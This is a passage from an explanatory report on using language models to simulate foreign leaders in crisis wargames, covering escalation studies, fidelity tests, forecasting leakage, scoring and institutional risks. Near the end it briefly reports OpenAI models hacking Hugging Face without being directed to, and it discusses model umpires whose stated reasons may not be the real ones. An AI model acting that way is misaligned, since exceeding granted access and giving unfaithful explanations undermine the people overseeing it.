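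The result also doesn't show how Japanese leaders would act, because no model played one and no people took the test. For an analyst, it shows that switching to a leader's language may change a simulated decision, though the new decision is not necessarily closer to what the leader would do. The same switch had a large effect on some of Touchent's nine models and none on others.

### Why do some games escalate and others not?

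League and Dawson (2026) expected to see the kind of escalation that Payne had found. Their September article for the website War on the Rocks, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

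League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They concede that they ran each version too few times to prove this. Unlike Payne's games, theirs left the goals open and had no menu of actions, so they also cannot tell which difference mattered. The table compares their results with those of the other games.

| Game | What the instructions or rules favoured | How players chose | Result |
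|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | National priorities, minus a penalty for escalation | Any action | Pressure below open conflict |
| Solopova and colleagues | No stated goal beyond the country briefings | Menu | Mostly cooperative reasoning, with severity rising |
| Payne, no deadline | Territory for the side that escalates further | Menu | Restraint from GPT-5.2, nuclear threats from Claude |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with defeat at a fixed time | Menu | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 in every game |
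| Touchent | Victory, with no retaliation possible | Scale from 0 to 10 | From no launches to launches in every run, depending on the model |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Goals that the players set themselves | Any action | No war |
| League and Dawson, third version | Settling the dispute on Red's terms | Any action | Nuclear use |

The objective seems to matter most. Players escalated when the game gave them something to win and escalation was a way to win it, and they held back when the instructions penalised escalation or set no goal. A menu of actions is neither sufficient nor necessary for escalation. Solopova and colleagues used one and got mostly cooperative reasoning, while League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons without one.

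But objectives cannot be the whole explanation. In Touchent's test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 received the same English prompt with the same goal, yet when Alpha was far ahead, Claude never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. No single label describes the difference between the models. GPT-5.2 was the restrained player in Payne's games without a deadline, but in Touchent's test it recommended destroying a defenceless opponent it had already beaten. That test was set in the final round, when Payne's deadline games would also lead us to expect GPT-5.2 to be most aggressive. An analyst who chose GPT-5.2 for its restraint in one scenario could find it aggressive in another.

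Training probably contributes as well. League and Dawson cite an earlier article by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame escalation on training text that contains a lot of deterrence theory and much less about how to calm a crisis. Payne suspects that human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to hold back and that the prospect of defeat can override this training, but accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. These explanations are compatible with League and Dawson's, because a model may have learned a lot about nuclear coercion in training but use it only when the game gives it a reason.

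The leader's goals are therefore the most delicate part of a simulation. If an analyst leaves them out, the model will supply its own, which in several of these games were stability and compromise. If the analyst specifies them, the model may do little more than work out the consequences of the analyst's assumptions. Running the game with competing sets of goals, much as Davis kept rival models of Saddam, would show how much the result depends on them, but not which set the real leader holds. When a leadership has left little evidence of its aims, the analyst's guess about them could determine whether the simulation ends in compromise or a nuclear strike.

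## How could the fidelity of a simulated decision maker be measured?

To test whether a simulated leader decides as the real one would, we need a real response to compare with the simulated one. None of the crisis games described so far allow this comparison, because no real leader had faced the same crisis. We also need a simpler method for the simulation to beat, such as guessing that the leader will do what he usually does, because a score means little without a baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a 100 per cent hit rate is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

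Each level of fidelity needs its own test, and a bad simulation can pass each test in a different way.

| Level | Test | Comparison | How a bad simulation can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country average | Match the averages in a survey | The average of neighbouring countries, and the same prompt with the wrong country named | The country's opinions happen to be close to the model's defaults |
| Spread | Match how far answers differ and which answers occur together | A second sample of real people | Random answers supply the variety |
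| Individual | Match each person's own answers | The commonest answer, and the same person's answers two weeks later | Most people agree, so the commonest answer is usually right |
| Response to a change | Match the effects found in a randomised experiment | A forecast of no change | The direction is obvious and nobody checks the size |
| Decision | Predict choices made after the model's training ended | How often the leader has acted this way before, and a plain forecast by the same model | There are few cases and the simulation is lucky |

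### Do a simulated person's answers belong together?

Suppose half of a population wants a larger army and higher taxes to pay for it, and the other half wants neither. A simulation in which half the people want only the larger army and the other half want only the higher taxes would correctly show 50 per cent support for each, but nobody in it would hold the same combination of views as a real person. An analyst looking for political factions would find two false ones instead of the real ones. Neither the dispersion ratio nor Cultural Divergence Preservation would reveal the problem, because both are calculated one question at a time.

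Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a test that compares whole people. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point, and measure the distance between two people by the average difference between their answers. They then calculate

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person.

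Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure reflects the people who are hardest to match. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample represents the population as well as a second sample of real people would. Higher values mean some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

Kumagae and Kaneko had six models simulate Americans from two surveys, using up to eight personal attributes and a few of each simulated person's earlier answers. They also built samples without a language model. One program drew each answer separately from the real percentages, ignoring any connection between a person's opinions. Another, called a copula, also reproduced the correlation between each pair of questions.

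| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey, United States | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than the program that drew each answer separately. That program had the advantage of using the real percentages from the people it was scored against. When the models' answers were adjusted to the same percentages, they did better than the program, so their answers partly reflected which opinions go together. They still did worse than the copula, a statistical model with no background knowledge of politics.

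Most of the six models were small and did little or no reasoning before answering. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the separately drawn answers but did not beat the copula. Generating more simulated people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, and the trend suggests they would need at least 500,000 to reach 1.

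Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the reverse distance, from each simulated person to the nearest real one, and found two kinds of failure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 produced people who were close to some real people but left others without a counterpart, so an analyst using these models might overlook a faction. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss-20b produced people whose combinations of answers were unlike those of any real person, which might lead an analyst to report a faction that doesn't exist.

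An older test of coherence, which compares how answers to different questions rise and fall together across demographic groups, would have missed this. On the World Values Survey, the program that drew every answer separately scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the real sample scored against each other. The new test has so far covered only Americans, and it needs the full answers of a few hundred real people, so it can't be run for a country without surveys.

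### The ceiling set by people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so no simulation can be expected to match them perfectly. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers after two weeks. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure. By that measure, the best simulation, which was right 72.8 per cent of the time, reaches 92 per cent of the human level. But always giving the commonest answer, which takes no account of the individual, already reaches 75 per cent. A fairer score counts only the improvement on that guess:

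share of possible gain = (accuracy − accuracy of commonest answer) ÷ (retest accuracy − accuracy of commonest answer).

Always predicting the most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time. The best simulation achieves 67 per cent of the possible gain over that baseline, and a simulation built from demographic details achieves 5 per cent.

Park and colleagues ran another check that analysts could easily copy. They simulated 200 of the participants again without telling the model anything about them. The simulations built from demographic details agreed with these generic answers 75 per cent of the time and with the real person only 61 per cent of the time. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, the simulations agreed with the generic answers 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent of the time.

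Retests also show when a simulation's variety comes from noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that simulated Americans' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, though it answered all the questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent. Raising the temperature, asking for diverse views and adding backstories can all weaken these correlations, but largely by making each simulated person answer more randomly.

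The difference shows up when researchers ask the same questions twice. Over ten days, real respondents moved from one side of an issue to the other in 8.1 per cent of cases. Simulated respondents from Qwen, with the usual remedies applied, did so in 15 to 18 per cent. An analyst who polled this simulated public before and after a crisis would see opinions shift even if the crisis had affected nobody. The study's own method, which gave each simulated person stable disagreements with their party, reduced the figure to 7.4 per cent. With Gemma, though, the same method produced simulated people who almost never changed their minds.

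A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, so stability alone is weak evidence of fidelity. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) questioned the same 30 simulated people 20 times with each of 31 models. On a measure of repeatability with a maximum of 1, the median model scored 0.87, and 23 of the models matched or exceeded a published human figure of 0.78.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses data from people who had repeated the same 17 experimental tasks to separate two kinds of individual accuracy: whether a simulation ranks people correctly on a given task, and whether it reproduces one person's pattern across tasks. Someone who has to deal with a particular general needs the second kind, because a simulation could correctly rate him as more cautious than his colleagues but be wrong about which risks he fears most.

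Researchers cannot repeat a crisis to see whether a leader would make the same decision again. The closest substitute is to check how consistently the leader has behaved in similar situations. If the leader has been erratic, no method can predict their decisions very accurately.

### Does the persona affect the decision?

Researchers can check a simulated response to a change against a randomised experiment, as Li and Ji did. There are no such experiments on heads of government, but an analyst can at least check that the simulated decisions change with details that should matter to the leader, such as the strength of a warning, and not with details that shouldn't, such as the order of two paragraphs.

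One way to measure fidelity is to compare a model's decisions with and without the persona. *ANIMASK* (2026) did this in simulated stories. Across 2,824 decision points, the models did most of what the personas called for even when the persona was removed, so a high rate of decisions "in character" is little evidence that the persona changed them. One character, Isolde Varne, put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When her persona called for force, the model backed down and took a more cautious course, both with and without the persona. *ANIMASK* also found that a character can describe its persona accurately in an interview and still decide as the default model would.

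Other personas do change decisions. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), two simulated leaders disputed a province in Snow Globe, the war-gaming system mentioned earlier. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. But the doves were prompted to avoid war at all costs, and the hawks to pursue their goals even if it meant war. The models followed an explicit instruction about war, which is much easier than inferring from a leader's history whether he would risk one. Hogan and Brennen also warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

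An analyst can simulate the same crisis three times, using the leader's persona, another leader's persona and no persona. If the decisions are the same each time, the analyst has learned nothing specific about the leader. If they differ, the persona affects them, but the analyst still needs to compare them with the leader's real decisions to find out whether the persona makes the simulation more accurate.

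### Why old crises are contaminated by memory

Comparing a simulation's decisions with historical ones can be misleading because models are trained on accounts of what happened. A model simulating Khrushchev may choose to send missiles to Cuba because its training data includes his decision to do so. It would pass the test even if, without that knowledge, its reasoning about American resolve would have led it not to send them.

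Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before the models' training data ended and some after. The models did better on the earlier questions, whose answers they could have seen. Instructing them to use only information from before 2023 removed 48 per cent of that advantage on average. It removed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because famous events appear often in the training text.

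The earlier questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek's error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen, so memory is the best explanation for its lead on the late-2024 questions.

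Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it used later information. Models trained specifically to reason kept 98.8 per cent of their reasoning free of later information, as instructed, yet they had a larger advantage on the questions they could remember than other models did. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that clean reasoning cannot rule out a leak, and that larger models are at greater risk because they memorise more. The models an analyst would most like to test are therefore the hardest to test on past events.

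Letting the model search the web can also leak later information, even with a date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71 per cent of them, the filtered search returned at least one page containing major information from after the date limit, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. One question, opened in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated with launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article displayed beside a link to news of a launch in December 2023.

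A page can reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For the question of whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war. El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which a page had given away the answer. Its error was 0.24 with pages without leaks, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, and 0.11 with pages containing strong leaks. A test that lets in leaked answers could therefore make a nearly useless forecaster look very good.

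A clean test uses decisions made after the model's training ended and gives the model only documents saved before each decision. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) met the first condition by choosing a conflict that began after all the tested models had been trained. Better still, an analyst can record the model's predictions before the event and later compare them with what happens. Either way, each new model needs new cases, because a crisis that is new to this year's model may be in the training data of next year's.

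Newly opened archives can partly get around this problem. The minutes of a 1985 meeting, for example, may reveal what a leader privately believed about the other side, even if the decision itself was already famous. Researchers can ask a model trained before the release about those beliefs and check its answers against the minutes. This tests the sort of assumption that Kent's board got wrong, although memoirs may already have revealed some of the answers.

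### Crisis datasets and disguised cases

Data on past crises can supply a base rate for how often leaders in similar situations have retaliated, and any simulation ought to predict retaliation more accurately than that base rate does. The International Crisis Behavior project catalogues crises between states. *What is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) analysed actions taken within 475 of them, combining events coded by people with a second set coded by machine, and modelled whether each type of action tends to shorten or prolong a crisis.

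They can also show whether simulated leaders as a group are too warlike or too mild. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which has models play out a dispute over Greenland, sorts its eight possible actions into the dataset's categories and compares the models' choices with what real governments did in superpower territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. Because this compares averages, a model could match how often real leaders retaliated but still retaliate in the wrong crises.

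Choosing similar cases also requires judgement, because few past crises resemble a quarrel between allies over Greenland, and a wider selection would include crises with quite different causes. A catalogue of crises omits confrontations that leaders defused before they became crises, so its base rates may overstate how often leaders fight. A language model may make the same mistakes when coding events as when simulating them, so human-coded events are the safer standard.

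An analyst can also disguise a historical case, as Green and Armstrong did for their role-players. But a model has been trained on far more history than a student has read, and may recognise the Cuban missile crisis from its structure alone. The analyst can ask the model to name the real case and discard any it identifies. Even when the model fails to name a case, memory of it may still influence the model's answer, and this influence can be absent from its stated reasoning.

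Disguised cases can test a model's general sense of conflict, but they also remove most of the culture that a simulated foreign leader is supposed to capture. To hide Khrushchev, the analyst has to remove the names, the ideology, the history and the style of speech, which leaves a leader of some large country deciding whether to put weapons on an island. A model that knew nothing about the Soviet Union might still predict that leader's decision correctly from the situation, as Green's students did with the Euphrates dam.

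### Blind judging

Experts can also judge simulations directly. In a careful test, the organisers would choose meetings whose real records are not widely known. For each meeting, they would collect the real transcript, a version by the model, and a version by a human red team given the same background as the model. They would match the length and translation style, remove the labels, and have country experts or former officials decide separately which version was real. The judges would also list anything the leader would not have said or could not have known.

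A judge who guessed among three versions would pick the real one a third of the time, so judges who do no better than that cannot tell which is real. If they reject the red team's versions as often as the model's, the model's failure may reflect how hard the task is. But with 30 meetings judged once each, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, so a small difference between the model and the red team could be due to chance.

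Blind judging is good at finding errors, such as the false legal claim that the Latvian attaché spotted in the George Mason game. It is much weaker evidence that a simulation is right, because judges can only compare the simulation with what they already believe about the leader. In September 1962, the best-informed judges in Washington thought a cautious Khrushchev was more plausible than the real one, and they would probably have chosen the fake if they had been shown transcripts of both.

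Researchers have long judged simulated people by their plausibility. *Generative Agents* (2023), an early study of model-driven characters in a small virtual town, had 100 people compare interview answers from four versions of the system with answers written by a human. Plausibility was a sensible standard for invented characters, who had no real counterparts to match, but it makes less sense for a real foreign president. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) notes that role-play tests mostly reward sounding like the character. A simulated Victorian vegetarian could pass them by writing elegant prose, even if it chose to buy meat when shopping.

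Checking a simulation's predictions against the leader's actions doesn't rely on the experts' picture of the leader. If the simulation gives a high probability to an action that every expert thinks absurd, and the leader then takes it, that is evidence of fidelity that the experts' judgments could not have provided.

### A worked example of scoring

The usual score for such predictions is the Brier score, which measures error:

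Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

Suppose a leader faces ten crises and retaliates in six. Before each crisis, an analyst runs a role-play many times, and the virtual leader always retaliates in 80 per cent of the runs. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of the six retaliations and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each of the other four crises. The average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.28. The table compares this with other ways of forecasting the same ten crises.

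| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A single role-play reply per crisis, always "retaliate", treated as certain | 0.40 |
| Role-play run many times, always 80% | 0.28 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Base rate, always 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% before each retaliation, 30% before the other crises | 0.06 |

The role-play is a worse forecast than a coin toss, even if it produced speeches, grievances and threats in the leader's own style. The base rate does better and takes one line of arithmetic, so the simulation adds nothing to the forecast. As the last row shows, a useful simulation would have to distinguish the crises in which the leader retaliates from those in which he doesn't.

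This comparison unfairly favours the base rate, because the 60 per cent figure could be known only after the ten crises were over. A fair test would estimate the rate from the leader's earlier behaviour or from that of similar leaders.

Ten cases are also weak evidence. If the leader had retaliated in seven crises instead of six, the role-play's constant forecast of 80 per cent would have tied with a constant forecast of 60 per cent, at 0.22. With eight retaliations, the role-play would have scored better, at 0.16 against 0.20. Even if the true chance of retaliation were 80 per cent each time, six or fewer retaliations in ten would still happen 12 per cent of the time. The role-play's deficit of 0.04 has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. With the same proportion of retaliations, it would take roughly 90 crises for a deficit of this size to exceed its margin of error.

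No leader faces 90 comparable crises. An agency could get enough cases by pooling smaller decisions across many leaders, such as whether to recall an ambassador or attend a summit. That would test the simulation method rather than any one virtual leader, so the agency should also report the scores for poorly documented governments separately, because good results for France could otherwise obscure bad ones for North Korea.

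### Role-play against a plain forecast

A simulation should at least predict more accurately than a base rate. A tougher comparison is a direct forecast, in which the same model reads the same documents and estimates how likely the leader is to act. If that forecast is as accurate as the simulation, having the model play the leader adds no accuracy.

Recent results suggest that the forecast will do well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time. Professionals still took the top four individual places, and they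 beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points. An analyst should therefore use the best available bots rather than an average of all of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that models rely on market prices and move whenever the market does, while good forecasters resist overreacting to news. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, and its remark that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin" no longer holds. But its point about markets matters for simulating closed governments. If a model gets much of its accuracy from prices and published forecasts, it will lose that help when predicting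 a decision that only a few people in Pyongyang know about.

Comparing a role-play with a forecast also requires scoring both on the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, an older model. That is better than one published score for a human crowd (0.149) and worse than another (0.121), but the three scores come from different questions, so they can't show whether o3 forecasts better than a crowd.

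No one seems to have published a comparison of forecasting and role-play on leaders' real decisions. The nearest evidence is the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, in which post-trained models mostly forecast Americans' opinions more accurately than they role-played them. War games don't provide this comparison, and their prompts often mix the two tasks. For example, Solopova and colleagues told each model that it was an analyst at a think tank and then had it choose actions for five governments, which falls between forecasting and role-play.

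One easy check requires no data on real decisions. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares a model's forecast of how a given character will behave in a trust game with how the same model then behaves when it plays the character. An analyst could do this with a virtual president. If the model forecasts a 30 per cent chance of retaliation but retaliates in 80 per cent of its role-plays, at least one of the two figures is wrong. Agreement wouldn't show that either figure is right, since both could come from the same stereotype.

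For the full test, an agency would write down each question and its possible answers before the decision, fix the model version and save the documents given to the model. It would then record the role-play's result, the plain forecast, the base rate and a human analyst's estimate, and score all four after the leader acts. Role-play by people worked when the parties interacted, so the test should also include role-plays in which models play all the parties.

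## What are the risks and benefits of using a simulated adversary?

Intelligence agencies and armed forces are adopting simulated adversaries before anyone has published a test of this kind. The practice is still new. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled war game, held in November 2025. Whether these tools are worth using depends on the task, because a simulation that misleads analysts about what a leader will do may still help them think of possibilities.

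| Use | What the simulation has to supply | What an error costs | What might catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | One good idea that the analysts had missed | Time spent on bad ideas | The analysts' own evidence |
| Training officers | Opponents that vary and react sensibly | Habits that work only against the model | Instructors |
| Stress-testing a plan | Damaging moves that the adversary could make | A weakness that nobody finds | Other tests of the plan |
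| Estimating what an adversary will do | The adversary's actual choice, with a realistic probability | A policy that rests on a wrong estimate | Often only the event itself |

Suppose a virtual leader proposes ten courses of action, nine of them worthless. The list still helps an analyst looking for hypotheses, who loses an afternoon but gets one useful idea, while an analyst who needs a forecast can't tell from it which of the ten to believe.

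If a simulated adversary defeats a plan in a stress test with a move that the real adversary has the forces to make, the planners have found a weakness, whether or not the real adversary would choose that move. They learn much less if the plan survives. For example, if a simulated leader makes no nuclear threat in 1,000 runs, the planners can be fairly sure that the model makes one in fewer than about 3 runs per 1,000, but this puts no upper limit on how often the real leader would make one.

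### The case for using one

Wolfe notes that human red teams are expensive and hard to scale. Few people know a foreign leadership well enough to play it, so most war games get one or two runs with one group of players. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), written by a war-gaming practitioner, describes running a scenario thousands of times before people play it, varying the starting conditions, enemy actions and dice rolls. The practitioner rates AI as a "decent (not perfect)" enemy player. League and Dawson say AI can complete hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months with people.

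Officer training has a similar shortage of good opponents. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that officers used to scripted exercises may learn to succeed in the exercise rather than to respond to an enemy who adapts. They want AI to vary the opposition while instructors stay in charge. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* also proposes that military educators help set limits on what the AI can do. In a course that Small Wars Journal describes, instructors prepared for models that make things up, and students spent two hours learning how to word prompts and when to override the model. Such precautions matter because an officer who practises against a single model can learn its habits just as easily as those of a scripted enemy.

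Brennan and colleagues report that three-quarters of participants in the April 2025 Snow Globe game said their AI assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, which is some evidence that models suggest new options. Three-quarters of the six players is not a whole number, so probably four answered the survey and three said yes. The assistants were advising the players, not playing an adversary, and nobody reports whether the new options were good. But the result is enough to make hypothesis generation worth trying, since bad suggestions do little harm there.

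Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour this kind of supporting role. They suggest using models to build scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, and search transcripts for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. They call games with only AI players a "category error" because war games are a way of studying human judgement. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also lists the extra runs as a benefit, but says that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight and empathy. It also says that models produce ideas free of human bias, which is hard to believe because they learned from human writing and lean towards Western values.

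### Matlin's five failure modes

In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no war game that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check.

The objection is that in an open-ended game, a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. A model playing an admiral may declare a blockade, and a model acting as umpire may then declare that the blockade works, without any calculation about ships. This objection applies even if models are good strategists, and *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) took the position that they were rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning.

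Matlin names five failure modes. The names are somewhat ambiguous, but each plausibly refers to something that has happened, or easily could, in games like those described earlier.

- **Decision laundering.** Officials put an assumption into a game and get it back looking like an independent finding. An analyst might tell a simulated Red to settle a dispute on its own terms, watch it use nuclear weapons, and report that "the simulation" expects nuclear use. Nobody then has to defend the assumption about Red's goals.
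- **Adjudication opacity.** Nobody can tell why the umpire ruled as it did. Players can press a human umpire on a ruling, but a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.
- **Role collapse.** A simulated player stops acting as its character and behaves like the model's default assistant, as Mistral 7B did when it drifted towards negotiation. If one model plays both sides, a crisis may end peacefully only because two copies of the same assistant were talking to each other.
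- **Escalation-through-adjudication.** The umpire makes the crisis worse, though no player chose to. One leader orders a patrol boat to shadow a ship, the umpire writes that they collide and 40 sailors die, and the other leader has to respond to the deaths. Payne could count the accidents in the nuclear games because an explicit rule produced them, whereas a model umpire can add accidents without anyone noticing.
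- **Failure of strategic imagination.** The model doesn't think of what a real adversary might do. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently reciting history. A model can therefore offer ideas that are new to a few players and still miss a move that would be new to everyone.

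According to Matlin, ordinary benchmarks cannot establish that a model is safe for these uses. War games can expose failures, but passing them is not enough to make a safety case for a model. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions, not to guide policy.

The best reply comes from League and Dawson, who argue that we should compare AI players with human players, not with perfection. Human players vary in background and mood, and war games encourage them to act more readily than they would in reality. Designers can control what an AI player knows and change one thing at a time. Human red teams can also mislead, yet nobody demands a safety case from them. The comparison is fair, although League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that would be a natural place to do the research they propose.

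Repeating a game helps less with AI players than with people. Running it with several groups of people averages out some of their quirks, but every run of one model has the same bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

Matlin's demand seems reasonable for estimates of what an adversary will do, but excessive for a list of ideas that analysts will check anyway. The two are hard to keep apart, because an idea from a virtual leader can pass through a series of summaries and reach a policymaker as an assessment after people have forgotten that it began as one of several suggestions.

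### Cohen's objection

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as an expert would. In a matrix game, players can propose any action and argue about whether it would succeed. Cohen says good designers care more about how players reach their decisions than about who wins, so a machine that produces thousands of outcomes supplies the less useful part.

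Unlike a model, human players also have grudges and favourites, and they forget. A model draws on far more information than even a very well-informed policy specialist, which Cohen considers a drawback. Human players treat survival as the point of the game, while a model searches for the best way to complete a task. Cohen also doubts that a game's secrets would be safe with a model, and cites OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being directed to.

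Forgetting is the strongest of these points, because a model can credit every leader it plays with knowledge the leader lacks, as Kent's drafters did with Khrushchev. The point about grudges is weaker. A human player's dislike of the facilitator is no evidence of how Tehran would act, and a persona prompt can give the model a grudge against a rival, even if the grudge then affects its speeches more than its decisions.

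Cohen, like Panda and Reddie, does not address who the human players are. A game with American players provides evidence about American judgement. When those players represent Iran or North Korea, they, like the model, are imagining a foreign leadership, and they may assume it thinks as they do. Replacing the model with people therefore does not necessarily make the game a more faithful simulation of either country's leaders.

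Practitioners accept some limits on AI's role in wargames. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) would let AI draft rulings but leave people to make them and to separate real insights from artefacts of the game. League and Dawson reply that future leaders will probably decide with AI advice, so a game without AI leaves out part of the team. This is a good reason to study how models behave in crises, but it doesn't show that a model can simulate a leader such as Kim Jong Un.

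### Fluent reasoning and confidence

A simulated leader can explain a decision at any length, and the explanation may make an analyst more confident without making the estimate more accurate. Heuer describes a study in which real information had this effect. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of past races from 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 items of information. On average their predictions did not improve, but all eight grew steadily more confident. The handicappers were receiving new facts, whereas a simulated leader's explanation adds no evidence to what was already in the prompt and the training data.

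In the Snow Globe game, everyone who answered the survey agreed that the AI assistant "seemed accurate", yet only one of the six players, the one with the most experience writing prompts, had asked it for its sources and reasoning. The scenario used invented country names, so players could not have checked many of the details. Brennan and colleagues consider a model's tendency to make things up an advantage in war games, because the model has to fill in a fictional world. That is reasonable in a game, but making things up is dangerous in an estimate because readers may mistake invented details for evidence. The survey shows that players readily trusted the assistants, but nobody scored the assistants' accuracy, so it is unknown whether that trust was justified.

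Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a machine instead of using one's own judgement. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, so those who defer to AI will gradually lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. The same could happen to country specialists who consult a virtual leader before forming a view.

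*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), written by three contributors to the Snow Globe article, sets out a wider plan for intelligence work. It calls for officers to verify what AI produces and for agencies to build trust in AI-generated insights, and it foresees systems that create new data to fill gaps. Officers could check that data against other sources when simulating a well-documented government, but for North Korea there may be no such sources. Teaching officers to trust the system would then remove their skepticism, one of the few remaining safeguards.

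### Agencies that share a model

When two agencies reach the same conclusion separately, policymakers reasonably take it more seriously. But if both consulted the same model, they may have made the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* makes this argument about software: using different teams or vendors no longer guarantees independent errors once they all rely on the same generative model. It builds on a model of coincident failures by Eckhardt and Lee. If two parties have the same chance of error on each question, and that chance varies from question to question, then

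P(both wrong) = (average chance of error)² + variance of the chance of error.

Suppose two agencies answer yes-or-no questions about foreign governments, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If every question is equally hard and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same question 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose they share a model that works well for well-documented governments but badly misleads them about others. Each agency is wrong on 5 per cent of the questions about well-documented governments, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on 80 per cent of the rest. Each agency's overall error rate is still 20 per cent, but the variance of the error rate across questions has risen from zero to 0.09.

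| | Independent errors | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| One agency wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 13% |
| Wrong when the two agree | 6% | 15% |

Agreement between the agencies is much less reassuring when they use the same model. For the poorly documented governments alone, an answer they agreed on would be wrong 94 per cent of the time.

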